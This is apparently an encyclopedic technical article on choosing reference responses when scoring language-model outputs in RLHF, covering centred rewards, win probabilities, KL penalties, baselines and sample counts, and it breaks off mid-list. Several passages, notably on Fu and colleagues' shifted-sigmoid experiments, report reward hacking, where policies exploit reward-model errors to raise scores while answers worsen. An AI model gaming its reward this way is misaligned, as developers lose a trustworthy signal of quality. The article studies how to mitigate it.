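# Choosing the reference response when language-model outputs are scored relative to a reference

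## What it means to score a response against a reference

Scoring a response against a reference means grading a language model's output by how much better it is than another response to the same prompt, called the reference response. Developers use these scores to train language models by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward, as well as to pick training data and compare finished models. The choice of reference determines what counts as a good result, and largely determines whether equal scores on two different prompts mean equally good results.

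The need for a reference comes from the way developers obtain the reward in the first place.

### Where the reward comes from

The usual route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides into three steps. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good answers to produce the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, also called the starting model because reinforcement learning starts from it. Second, people compare responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict which response people prefer. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Third, the language model in training generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In this step, the language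 model is called the policy, which is a probability distribution over responses for each prompt.

OpenAI's InstructGPT made this recipe standard. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts for the first step, 33,000 for the second and 31,000 for the third. The prompts in the third step had no human labels, so the policy learned about human preferences in that step only through the reward model, which had been trained on comparisons.

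Turning comparisons into numbers takes a statistical model, and nearly everyone uses the one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking competitors from the results of paired games. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. The chance that y beats a rival response y′ is then

P(y beats y′) = sigmoid(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a one-half chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 raises that chance to 0.88. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain that this formula assumes each response has a fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between two such biases follows a logistic distribution. Real annotators may not fit these assumptions, but the formula works well enough that people still use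 it.

### The prompt offset

The formula contains only a difference, and this has an awkward consequence. Take two prompts. Prompt A asks for the capital of Australia, and prompt B asks for a limerick about a lighthouse. Suppose the reward model gives these numbers:

| | Output | Reference response | Difference | Chance that the output wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Prompt B | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.88 |

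Adding 10 to every reward for prompt B raises the limerick's reward from 1 to 11 and the reference's from -1 to 9. The difference is still 2 and the predicted chance is still 0.88, so the two versions of the reward model fit any set of same-prompt comparisons equally well. But the answer about Australia, whose reward is 5 in both versions, scores higher than the limerick in the first version and lower in the second.

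The constant that one can add in this way is the prompt offset. According to *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), the offset doesn't affect comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't affect which of them is chosen as best. It can change any decision that pools responses from many prompts, such as keeping the top 30 percent of a dataset. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the more general point that the training loss carries no direct information about whether a response is good in absolute terms, only about which of two responses to one prompt should score higher.

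Rewards for different prompts are not comparable because of a limitation in the data, not in the Bradley–Terry formula. Comparisons determine the rewards up to a single shared constant as long as they link all the items, directly or through other items. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of a dataset that compares poems with poems and code with code but never a poem with code, and so provides no basis for comparing the two kinds. Ordinary preference data is an extreme case, because no comparison links responses to different prompts. Comparing responses across prompts would add those links, and Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in comparing only responses to the same prompt, although this remains common practice.

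The offset in a real reward model can hold useful information, even when the model was trained on pairwise comparisons, which leave the offset free. One network scores all the prompts, and what it has learned about quality on one may carry over to another. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this with six open reward models on 378 prompts, each with four human-rated responses. For each model, they kept the 30 percent of responses with the highest raw rewards, pooled over all prompts. The kept responses had a mean helpfulness between 3.20 and 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random pick. Subtracting the mean reward of twelve reference responses to the same prompt before selecting lowered the mean helpfulness for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The two largest drops came from models trained on pairwise preferences, so the loss was not limited to the three models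 trained on direct ratings, which do fix the offset.

### Three scores

Scoring a response against a reference removes the offset by subtraction. Let r_ref(x) be the reference reward, which is either the reward model's output for the reference response or a statistic of several such outputs, such as their mean. Three common scores use r_ref(x).

Centring a reward means subtracting the reference reward for the same prompt, which gives d = r(x, y) − r_ref(x). Any constant added to all rewards for that prompt appears in both terms and cancels.

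The win probability, sigmoid(d), is the chance under the Bradley–Terry model that people would prefer the output to the reference response. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) train policies directly on this probability and call the method Preference as Reward.

The third score is the logarithm of the win probability, log sigmoid(d). Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) derive it in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* from the aim of producing "good" responses, meaning those that would win against the reference.

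The three agree on the order of responses to a single prompt. They differ in how much they pay for improvement:

| Centred reward d | Win probability | Log of the win probability |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | −4.02 |
| −2 | 0.12 | −2.13 |
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | −0.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| 4 | 0.98 | −0.02 |

Going from d = 2 to d = 4 adds 2 to the centred reward but only 0.1 to the win probability. This flattening is called saturation. The win probability saturates at both ends, so it also barely rises when an output far below the reference gets somewhat better. The log score saturates only at the top. Below the reference, it rises almost as fast as the centred reward, as the step from −4 to −2 shows.

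Centring has to come before any non-linear transformation because, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues warn, transforming the raw reward carries over its arbitrary offset. For prompt B, applying the sigmoid without centring turns the limerick's reward of 1 into 0.73 and the reference's −1 into 0.27. Adding 10 to both rewards puts both results above 0.999, with a gap of about 0.0001 between them, which would leave a policy almost nothing to learn from. With centring, the win probability is 0.88 whether or not the 10 is added.

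In the example, centring puts the limerick (d = 2) ahead of the answer about Australia (d = 1), and no offset can reverse that order. The limerick may still not be the better response, because its reference may have been poor. Equal win probabilities on two prompts mean that the two responses are equally likely to beat their respective references, so they indicate similar quality only to the extent that the references are similar in quality.

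### Judges that only compare

So far, the reference has helped interpret a score that means little by itself, but some judges don't produce such a score. Developers can give a language model a prompt, two responses and instructions, and ask which response is better. This method doesn't work on a single response, so a training run that uses it needs a second text to compare with every output.

A judge prompt printed in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the simple form. Response A is the model's answer, response B is "a high-quality reference answer", and the verdict is A or B. In *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) get a finer score by asking the judge whether one response is better than the other and reading off the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Because language models tend to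 favour a response for its position in the prompt, they ask in both orders and average the results. An output identical to the reference then scores exactly 0.5, as it would under sigmoid(d). *Writing-RL* (2025) uses the same bias to make winning harder, by always putting the model's output second, where the judge favours it less.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *RRC* that such probabilities often collapse when the judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict, which leaves them poorly calibrated as rewards. Their method instead counts a response's wins, either against other outputs for the same prompt or against a small set of reference responses.

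A judge's pairwise verdicts can also run in a circle, where the first response beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. No assignment of rewards can reproduce such a circle, so the verdicts can't come from an underlying centred reward. The choice of reference therefore matters more for a comparing judge than for an ordinary reward model. Changing the reference shifts a reward model's scores for all outputs to a prompt by the same amount, which keeps their order, but it may reverse the order in which a comparing judge ranks two outputs.

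### Two other things called a reference

Most RLHF training also subtracts a KL penalty from the reward. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty keeps the policy near a fixed model called the reference policy, which is usually the starting model. Lambert describes a coefficient, beta, that sets the penalty's strength, with a larger beta keeping the policy closer to the reference policy.

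The penalty compares the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy assign to the same output, so the reference policy doesn't need to generate any text. If the policy has become twice as likely as the starting model to produce a certain output, the penalty is beta times the logarithm of 2, or about 0.07 when beta is 0.1. The reference reward is the reward model's score for a different text, the reference response. The reference policy and the reference response are easy to confuse because one model often supplies the probabilities for the penalty and also writes the reference response. But a developer can take the reference response from elsewhere, such as a stronger model, and still compute the penalty against the starting model.

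The reference can also be confused with a target answer that outputs are rewarded for resembling. Older research on text generation uses "reference-based" in this sense. For example, ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that an output shares with a reference answer, and BERTScore uses a language model to measure similarity of meaning. A word-for-word copy of the reference gets the top ROUGE-L score, but its win probability against the reference is only one half, and a better response can have a higher win probability.

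Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, show that rewarding similarity to a reference can make a policy worse. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on open-ended questions and had GPT-4 rate its answers from 1 to 5. The model scored 3.59 before training, 3.37 after training with ROUGE-L as the reward, and 3.49 with BERTScore. An ordinary reward model, which saw no reference answer, raised the score to 3.99, though part of that gain may reflect a bias in GPT-4's ratings toward long answers. Fine-tuning directly on the reference answers gave 2.59, which suggests that many of them were worse, at least by GPT-4's ratings, than what the model already wrote, and so similarity to them was a poor reward.

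The problem was rewarding similarity itself, since a scorer can use a reference answer and still judge quality. The same researchers trained a small scorer, PrefBERT, to predict an answer's quality rating given its reference, and the policy trained with it scored 3.98.

Some recent work still rewards a policy for resembling the reference. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) trains a classifier to tell expert demonstrations from the policy's own responses, and rewards the policy for responses that the classifier classifies as expert. This suits a developer who wants the policy to reproduce the demonstrated behaviour. In the following sections, the policy is meant to beat the reference instead.

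### The candidates

The simplest reference is a single response sampled from the starting model. With several samples, a developer can use the average of their rewards or a high quantile, such as the 85th percentile that Wang, Nagpal and colleagues estimate from 64 samples per prompt. A developer can also keep all the samples and score an output by the share of them that it beats. A stronger model or a person can write the reference response instead. The dataset may already contain a response that annotators preferred, or a developer may write one by hand, such as a stock refusal for harmful requests. Finally, the reference can come from the policy during training. One method in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) picks one of the policy's responses to a prompt at random and has the judge compare all the others with it.

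## What the choice of reference can and cannot change

With the plain centred reward and the usual training objective, subtracting a reference reward that depends only on the prompt does not change the best possible policy. A stronger reference response is harder to beat, but it does not produce a better policy in this setting. The choice of reference matters when the score is non-linear, when training uses a limited number of noisy samples, or when somebody compares scores from different prompts.

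### Why the reference reward cancels

Write π(y | x) for the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, and π₀(y | x) for the same probability under the starting model. RLHF with a KL penalty looks for the policy that maximises, on each prompt,

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀),

where the average runs over the policy's own responses and β is the penalty coefficient, beta. The KL divergence is also an average over the policy's responses, namely of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), so both terms fit under one average:

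β × average of log[ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / π(y | x) ].

The numerator inside the logarithm is not yet a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by its sum, Z(x), gives one:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

In terms of π*, the objective is β log Z(x) − β × KL(π, π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π*. Its probability for each response is the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

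Replacing r(x, y) with the centred reward r(x, y) − r_ref(x) multiplies every numerator by exp(−r_ref(x)/β), which is the same for all responses to the prompt. It also multiplies the sum Z(x) by this factor, so the two factors cancel.

A real policy never quite reaches π*, since one network has to serve every prompt and training stops at some point, but r_ref(x) still cancels when policies are compared. Subtracting it lowers every policy's average reward on prompt x by exactly r_ref(x), so their ranking doesn't change. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* that the same holds for objectives that count only the best of several responses, because shifting every reward by a constant shifts the highest one by the same constant.

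### Two prompts and their rewards

For the question about Australia's capital (prompt A) and the request for a limerick about a lighthouse (prompt B), the developer has this time sampled many responses from the starting model and knows how their rewards are spread. Training then produces one new output per prompt, and the developer wants to score both.

| | Mean reward of starting model | Standard deviation | Reward of the new output |
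|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Prompt B | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

On raw rewards, the answer about Australia leads by 4.5 points. We can learn little about the two outputs from this lead, because even an average starting-model answer to prompt A beats the new limerick by 3.5 points. A limerick four standard deviations above the starting model's mean would have a reward of 1, the same as an answer about Australia two standard deviations below the mean. The lead also depends on the prompt offset. Adding 5 to every reward for prompt B would raise the limerick's reward to 4.5 and put it ahead.

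### Centring without the curve, and the curve without centring

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested the cancellation by training on the centred reward, d, without the log-sigmoid used in their own score, log sigmoid(d). They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF, and a reward model with 220 million parameters. The centred reward performed no differently from the raw reward, as the derivation predicts. Their runs lasted 20,000 steps, enough to converge, so a difference in learning speed alone would have had time to fade.

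Applying the log-sigmoid without centring is the same as using a reference reward of 0 for every prompt, and it did worse than the raw reward. The two prompts show how this can happen. The slope of log sigmoid(r), which is the rate at which the score rises with the reward, is 1 − sigmoid(r). At the starting model's mean reward, the slope is 0.05 on prompt A and 0.73 on prompt B, the limerick prompt. Training would therefore push about fifteen times harder on limericks, only because the mean reward is 3 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether a threshold of 0 is too high, too low or about right, whereas a threshold taken from actual responses can be interpreted.

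Fu and colleagues ran a similar test with the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which has the same S shape as the sigmoid but runs from −1 to 1. Policies trained on the tanh of the centred reward beat the starting model more often than policies trained on the tanh of the raw reward. Training begins from a copy of the starting model, so centred rewards begin near zero, where the curve is steepest, while raw rewards may begin anywhere on the curve, including where it is flat.

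One result seems to contradict the derivation. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) subtracted the mean reward of a few stored responses from the starting model and applied no curve. They still report better policies than with ordinary PPO. An outside reward model scored their policy's outputs higher on 52 to 74 percent of prompts, depending on the dataset.

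But their method changed the scale of the reward as well as its zero point. Centred rewards are smaller than raw ones, so they multiplied the centred rewards by the ratio of the average raw reward to the average centred reward. If those averages are 4 and 0.5, the factor is 8. Multiplying the reward by 8 has the same effect on the best policy as dividing beta by 8, which lets the policy move much further from the starting model. They also dropped the common step of dividing rewards by their running standard deviation, because they found it hindered learning. The gain may come from these changes of scale, and the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the centring.

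The scale of the reward alone can matter a great deal. In Fu and colleagues' main comparison, PPO on raw rewards ended with a length-adjusted win rate of 0.1 percent against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of instructions. Their own method, which takes the sigmoid of the centred reward, reached 71 percent. But a method with no reference response, which rescales rewards linearly using the lowest and highest seen so far, reached 67 percent. A linear map can only shift and shrink the reward, so most of the improvement didn't require a reference.

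### Where the cancellation fails

The derivation assumes that the score is the reward minus a constant. A win probability is not of that form, since sigmoid(r − r_ref) doesn't equal sigmoid(r) minus anything fixed. Changing the reference then changes the gaps between responses and with them the best policy. For the log of the win probability, the effect is easy to write down, because exp(log sigmoid(d)) is just the win probability:

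π*(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) × (probability that y beats the reference)^(1/β).

When beta is 1, the training target is the starting model with each response's probability reweighted by its chance of beating the reference. Changing the reference changes those chances and therefore the target.

It also assumes a reward for each response that exists apart from the reference, which a judge that only compares two texts doesn't supply.

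The derivation also applies only to exact averages. Training estimates these averages from a few sampled outputs, and the reference reward affects how noisy the estimates are.

Finally, the cancellation works separately within each prompt, so the choice of reference can still affect a step that compares scores from different prompts, such as selecting the best examples from a pool. Adding centred rewards from several reward models is safe, because the total of the reference rewards depends only on the prompt, but adding log scores can make the ranking of responses depend on the references. Wang and colleagues give an example with two properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, each with its own reward model and reference. One response beats each reference with probability 0.9. Another beats the first reference with probability 0.45 and the second with probability 0.99. Their summed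 rewards are equal, because the second response's large lead on one property offsets its deficit on the other. Summed log scores favour the first response, whose chance of beating both references is 0.81 rather than 0.45, if the two verdicts are independent. Lowering the reference for one property makes its score level off sooner and shifts training towards the other property, so the references act like the weights in an ordinary sum.

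These failures suggest judging any candidate reference by how it distorts the reward for improvement (bias), how much noise it adds (variance), and whether the resulting scores mean the same thing on different prompts (comparability).

### Bias

For the two curved scores, the reference determines where an output sits on the curve. The slope at that point shows how much of a small improvement gets through:

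| Centred reward d | Slope of d | Slope of sigmoid(d) | Slope of log sigmoid(d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 0.045 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.045 | 0.05 |

If the reference is much too strong, with a reward 3 points above what the policy usually gets, an improvement from d = −3 to d = −2 raises the win probability by only 0.07, compared with 0.23 for an improvement from 0 to 1. The win probability therefore gives the policy a weak signal when it has the most to learn. The log score rises by 0.92 for the improvement from −3 to −2, almost as much as the reward itself.

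Fu and colleagues tried something close to this. One of their curves was a steeper sigmoid shifted 3 points to the right, which has the same effect as adding 3 to the reference reward. Policies trained with it had low win rates early on, as the curve's flat start would suggest. Once they reached the steep part, the score rose sharply and levelled off. Reward hacking followed, with the policies exploiting the reward model's errors to raise their reward while their answers got worse.

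When outputs fall far below the reference, the sigmoid also rewards variable quality over steady quality, because it is convex there. A policy whose outputs land at d = −1 half the time and at d = −5 the other half has an average win probability of 0.14. A policy that always lands at d = −3 has the same average reward but a win probability of only 0.05. The log score is concave everywhere, so its average is slightly higher for the steady policy (−3.05 against −3.16), while the average centred reward is the same for both.

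The log score stays almost linear below its reference, so it avoids the weak signal. But a linear score is the raw reward plus a constant, and the constant cancels. If the policy never approaches the reference, the developer is therefore left with ordinary raw-reward training, including any tendency it has towards reward hacking, despite having chosen a reference and applied the logarithm.

A reference that is too weak flattens both scores. At d = 3, improving the output barely raises either score, even if the output is still poor and has only beaten a worse reference. When the reference is good, however, developers often want this flattening. Wang and colleagues compare a response that beats a good reference 99 percent of the time with one that beats it 99.9 percent of the time. With beta equal to 1, training on raw rewards multiplies the likelihood of the second response relative to the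 first by ten, compared with the starting model, while training on the log score multiplies it by 1.01. A person would hardly notice the difference between the two responses, and the reward model probably can't detect it reliably.

Fu and colleagues found that capping the reward, or raising beta from 0.01 to 0.1, lowered the reward that policies reached but improved their win rates. This supports restraining optimisation at high rewards. They consider low rewards relatively safe to optimise and think hacking starts at high ones. On that view, a good reference is one that the policy can match but has not yet surpassed, so the best choice changes as the policy improves.

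### Variance

Each training step estimates a gradient, which is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters so that its average reward rises. For one sampled output, the estimate is

(r − r_ref) × s,

where s is the direction that makes this output more likely. A positive centred reward makes the output more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Averaged over everything the policy might write, s is zero, because probabilities sum to one and can't all rise together. The reference reward therefore drops out of the average gradient. As *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) recounts, Williams showed this in 1992 for any constant, which the reinforcement-learning literature calls a baseline. The baseline does change how much single estimates scatter around their average.

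Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give the exact variance. Let m be the policy's mean reward on the prompt minus the reference reward. The variance contains m² times the average squared length of s, together with a term for any correlation between that length and the reward. When length and reward are unrelated and the average gradient is small, the noise is roughly proportional to

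(variance of the rewards) + m².

On prompt A, the rewards have a mean of 3 and a variance of 1. If the reference reward equals the mean, m is 0 and the sum of the variance and m² is 1. With no reference, m is 3 and the sum is 10, so a developer would need about ten times as many samples for an equally precise gradient. An excellent reference response with a reward of 6 makes the gradient just as noisy as using no reference, because m is then −3. On prompt B, the sum is 0.25 with the mean as the reference reward and 1.25 with no reference.

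A weighted mean, in which outputs with a longer s count for more, is a slightly better baseline than the plain mean. *KL for a KL* (2026) derives this optimum from the fact that the squared length of the estimate is a quadratic function of the baseline. Han and Hu expect the difference to matter for language models, since long responses have a longer s and length tends to correlate with reward. The plain mean is much easier to estimate, though, and *KL for a KL* uses the value function, which is the predicted average reward, instead of the optimum.

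Most training algorithms already subtract something like the mean. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the policy's reward, and uses the difference between the actual and predicted reward. If a developer subtracts 3 from all rewards for a prompt, the critic learns to predict 3 less, and after that the reference makes no difference. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no critic. It samples several outputs per prompt and subtracts their mean reward, so a shared reference reward cancels immediately. By Han and Hu's formulas, and under the same simplification as above, estimating the mean from a group of eight leaves only about a seventh more noise than knowing it exactly. The ninefold excess on prompt A is therefore a problem mainly for algorithms that use neither method, or while a critic is still learning.

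Large rewards make critics harder to train. Fu and colleagues found that the critic was unstable when they trained on raw rewards and steadier when they used their bounded score. The bounded score helped less under GRPO, which has no critic. This supports their view that much of the score's benefit comes from making the critic easier to train.

How often the developer draws the reference also matters. The reward of a single response sampled from the starting model differs from that model's mean reward by a random amount, typically about 1 on prompt A and 0.5 on prompt B. The developer can draw this response once and keep it for the whole run, as Shen and colleagues do to avoid extra sampling during training, or draw a new one at each step.

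Early in training, when the policy still resembles the starting model, keeping one reference per prompt and drawing a fresh one each time both roughly double the noise in the plain centred reward, averaged over prompts. The output's reward and the reference's reward each typically differ from the prompt's mean reward by about one standard deviation. If the developer keeps the reference, its error is constant for that prompt, so a critic can learn it. A critic can't predict the error of a fresh reference, but subtracting the group mean still removes it if all outputs in the group share that reference.

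With a curved score, keeping one reference per prompt is riskier than drawing a fresh one each time. Suppose the reference kept for prompt A has a reward of 5, two standard deviations above the mean. The policy then starts around d = −2, where the sigmoid's slope is 0.10 instead of the 0.25 it has at d = 0. Because the same reference is used every time the prompt comes up, a random sampling error becomes a lasting bias. With fresh draws, the policy trains on the average over strong and weak references.

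A badly placed baseline can make gradients noisier, and *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) shows that it can also change which policy a finite training run reaches. In one experiment, an agent moved through four rooms containing three goals with rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0.3. With a constant baseline of −1, the agent's behaviour quickly lost its randomness and often settled on a worse goal, whereas with a baseline of 1, every plotted run reached an optimal policy. This is plausibly because a low baseline makes every reward look like a success, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever it happened to try first. A weak reference response could do the same to a language model trained without a critic or group mean, although a small grid of rooms is thin evidence for that.

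Large training systems often generate outputs with separate software or a slightly older copy of the policy, so the outputs don't come from the current policy. To correct for this, developers weight each output by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the model that wrote it. They usually cap these weights because very large ratios would dominate the estimate. Han and Hu show that with capped weights, s no longer averages to zero, so adding a constant to every reward changes the average update and not just its noise.

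Two other papers analyse the effect of such a constant. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) studies training without the full weights. The best policy is then a stationary point of training only if the baseline equals the highest average KL-penalised reward that any policy can achieve on the prompt. Shifting the baseline by a constant can make the policy more cautious about responses that the data barely cover. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) finds that with capped weights, a negative baseline acts like a soft KL penalty, limiting responses that have become far more likely than they were when the data were generated. A positive baseline makes the policy more deterministic, the opposite of what happened in the four rooms. In this kind of training, a developer who changes the reference may unknowingly change the strength of regularisation. Subtracting a group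 mean still removes any constant that the whole group shares.

### Comparability

Subtracting a reference reward gives all prompts a common zero point. Wang and colleagues do this when they plot rewards from many prompts in one histogram. They subtract the median reward of the starting model's responses to each prompt, so zero always corresponds to a typical starting-model response. But subtraction doesn't change the spread of rewards within a prompt. With the mean as the reference, a centred reward of 1 is one standard deviation above zero on prompt A, where the standard deviation is 1, and two above zero on prompt B, where it is 0.5.

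Whether those two scores are equal depends on what one wants to compare. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, both outputs have a 0.73 chance of beating a response with the mean reward, so they are equally good by win probability. But the starting model produces such a good limerick much more rarely than such a good answer about Australia.

Comparisons determine the differences between rewards so, unlike the offset, the spread is not arbitrary. But it depends on how consistently annotators judge the responses as well as how much the responses differ in quality. Sun and colleagues note that the formula absorbs the randomness in the judgements into the reward values. If annotators agree about capitals and disagree about limericks, the rewards for the responses about capitals will be further apart than those for the limericks, even if the responses differ no more in quality.

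Matrenok and colleagues want training to focus more on difficult prompts, and they treat a low average reward under the starting model as a sign of difficulty. For continuous rewards, such as the share of tests a program passes, they therefore assume that all prompts share a fixed range on which a given value means the same thing. Without such a range, they argue, one could give a prompt any average reward by adding a constant to its rewards, without changing its training problem, so a difference between two prompts' averages might be due only to different offsets.

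Reward models trained on comparisons between responses to the same prompt aren't guaranteed to score different prompts over the same range, so the means of 3 and −1 don't show that limericks are harder for the starting model than capitals. Shen and colleagues nevertheless call prompts with a low average reward challenging. Raw rewards from six open reward models helped to pick out good responses across prompts, which gives this interpretation some support, but a developer would have to check that it holds for their own reward model.

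The spread also affects how far training moves the policy on each prompt, and no reference reward can change this as long as the score is linear. If the starting model's rewards follow a normal curve, multiplying its probabilities by exp(r/β) raises the mean reward by the variance divided by β. With β equal to 1, the best policy raises the mean reward from 3 to 4 on prompt A, but only from −1 to −0.75 on prompt B.

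Dividing each centred reward by the prompt's standard deviation evens this out, so both prompts improve by one standard deviation, to 4 and −0.5. This also changes the objective. Dividing by 0.5 doubles the rewards for prompt B, which is equivalent to halving beta there, and Matrenok and colleagues warn that rescaling prompts separately upsets the balance between reward and KL penalty unless beta changes too. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group of outputs. Matrenok and colleagues show that this cancels any scale factor shared by all rewards for a prompt, including one that a developer introduced on purpose to make some prompts count for more.

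## One sample from the starting model, or the average of a few

The least compute-intensive way to get a reference response is to have the starting model answer each training prompt once before reinforcement learning begins. The reward model scores these answers, and the developer stores one number per prompt to subtract during training. But a single answer may be unusually good or bad for the starting model.

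### The luck of a single draw

On prompt A, the question about Australia's capital, the starting model's rewards have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. A single sample might be a crisp answer with a reward of 4 or a rambling one with a reward of 2. The new output has a reward of 4, so its centred reward would be 0 against the crisp answer and 2 against the rambling one, although it is 1 above the starting model's mean. On prompt B, the limerick, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the new output is 0.5 above the mean. On both prompts, the typical error from using one sample is as large as the improvement the developer wants to measure.

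The error is the same for every output to a prompt, so it acts as an offset for that prompt. Subtracting the reference reward therefore replaces the reward model's arbitrary offset with a smaller, random one, which can still put outputs to different prompts in the wrong order.

Averaging the rewards of k independent samples divides the typical error by the square root of k:

| Samples per prompt (k) | Typical error, prompt A | Typical error, prompt B | Chance that the limerick wrongly scores higher |
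|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 22% |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 8% |

The last column gives the chance that the limerick (true centred reward 0.5) scores higher than the answer about Australia (true centred reward 1), assuming that rewards are normally distributed. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, so the first few samples help the most.

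When a model is trained on the plain centred reward, a reference that happens to score high or low adds noise to the gradient but doesn't bias it, because the reference is independent of the output being scored. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) gives this independence as the condition for an unbiased gradient. Under the simplified noise formula from the previous section, using an average of k samples produces 1 + 1/k times as much noise as using the exact mean. That is twice the noise with one sample, a third more with three and a fifth more with five. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) criticizes GRPO on similar grounds, since its baseline is also an average over a small group, though of the current policy's outputs.

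A stored error matters more when training repeats prompts. In a single pass, each error affects one step, and errors on thousands of prompts largely cancel.

Sampling more references takes fairly little compute because the starting model can generate them all once, before training. *BASIS* (2026), a method for training on problems with checkable answers, uses a stored mean of this kind. Sampling several answers to every training prompt takes a few hours on the four-GPU machine that also runs the training. The stored means gradually go out of date as the policy improves, so *BASIS* recalibrates them against the policy's current results, which takes less than a millisecond per step.

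### Averaging before or after the sigmoid

With the plain centred reward, it makes no difference whether the developer subtracts the average reference reward or subtracts each reference reward separately and averages the results. With the win probability, there are two different scores:

sigmoid(r − average of the reference rewards)

average of sigmoid(r − reference reward), taken over the references

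Suppose the two references for prompt A have rewards of 2 and 4, and the new output has a reward of 4. The average reference reward is 3, so the first score is sigmoid(4 − 3), or 0.73. The second is the average of sigmoid(4 − 2) and sigmoid(4 − 4), which is 0.69. The scores differ because the sigmoid is curved. Replacing a reference of 3 with one of 2 raises the win probability by 0.15, but replacing it with one of 4 lowers it by 0.23, so the two changes don't cancel. For an output below the average reference, the gain is larger than the loss. Averaging after the sigmoid therefore pulls scores towards one half, especially on prompts where the starting model's rewards vary more. With a very large number of references, the answer about Australia would score 0.73 by the first method and 0.70 by the second, while the limerick would score 0.62 by both.

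The second score is easier to interpret. It is the modelled chance that people would prefer the output to a random response from the starting model, and its average over prompts is the policy's predicted win rate against that model. The first score is the modelled chance of beating an imaginary response with average reward. Fu and colleagues compared predicted win probabilities with the verdicts of DeepSeek-V3, a language model they used as a judge. The two agreed well until the predicted probability passed about 0.8, after which the relationship weakened.

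Averaging after the sigmoid also limits the effect of outlier references. Suppose nine of ten references for prompt A have a reward of 3 and the tenth is gibberish with a reward of −17. The average reference reward drops from 3 to 1, which raises the first score for the new output from 0.73 to 0.95. The second score rises only to 0.76, because one reference out of ten can move it by at most 0.1.

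The number of references, k, also affects the two scores differently. One freshly drawn reference is enough to make the second score correct on average, so adding more only reduces noise. The expected value of the first score shifts as k grows. On prompt A, it rises from 0.70 with one reference to 0.73 with many.

*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) introduces A*-PO, which has a similar bias. Its reference reward is an estimate of β log Z(x), the highest KL-penalised reward that any policy can reach on the prompt. The developer samples several starting-model responses in advance, averages exp(r/β) over them, and multiplies the logarithm of that average by β. Taking the logarithm after averaging makes the estimate too low on average. With β = 1, the true value on prompt A is 3.5 if rewards are normally distributed, but an estimate from one sample is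 just that sample's reward, which averages 3. Because the reference reward is estimated in advance, the policy has to generate only one output per prompt at each training step.

If the judge can only compare texts, the developer can't average the references' rewards before the comparison, because no text corresponds to an average reward. The developer can still compare the output with each of several references and average the verdicts. This takes one judgement per reference, or two if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

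### Contrastive rewards

Shen and colleagues, who subtract the mean reward of a few stored responses and call the result a contrastive reward, tested how many responses are needed. They fine-tuned Llama 7B, an open model from Meta, on three datasets:

- HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of 161,000 conversations with preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness
- OpenAI's summaries of Reddit posts, with 117,000 training comparisons
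- a safety dataset from Peking University, from which they kept 95,000 training pairs whose preferred answer was also labelled safe

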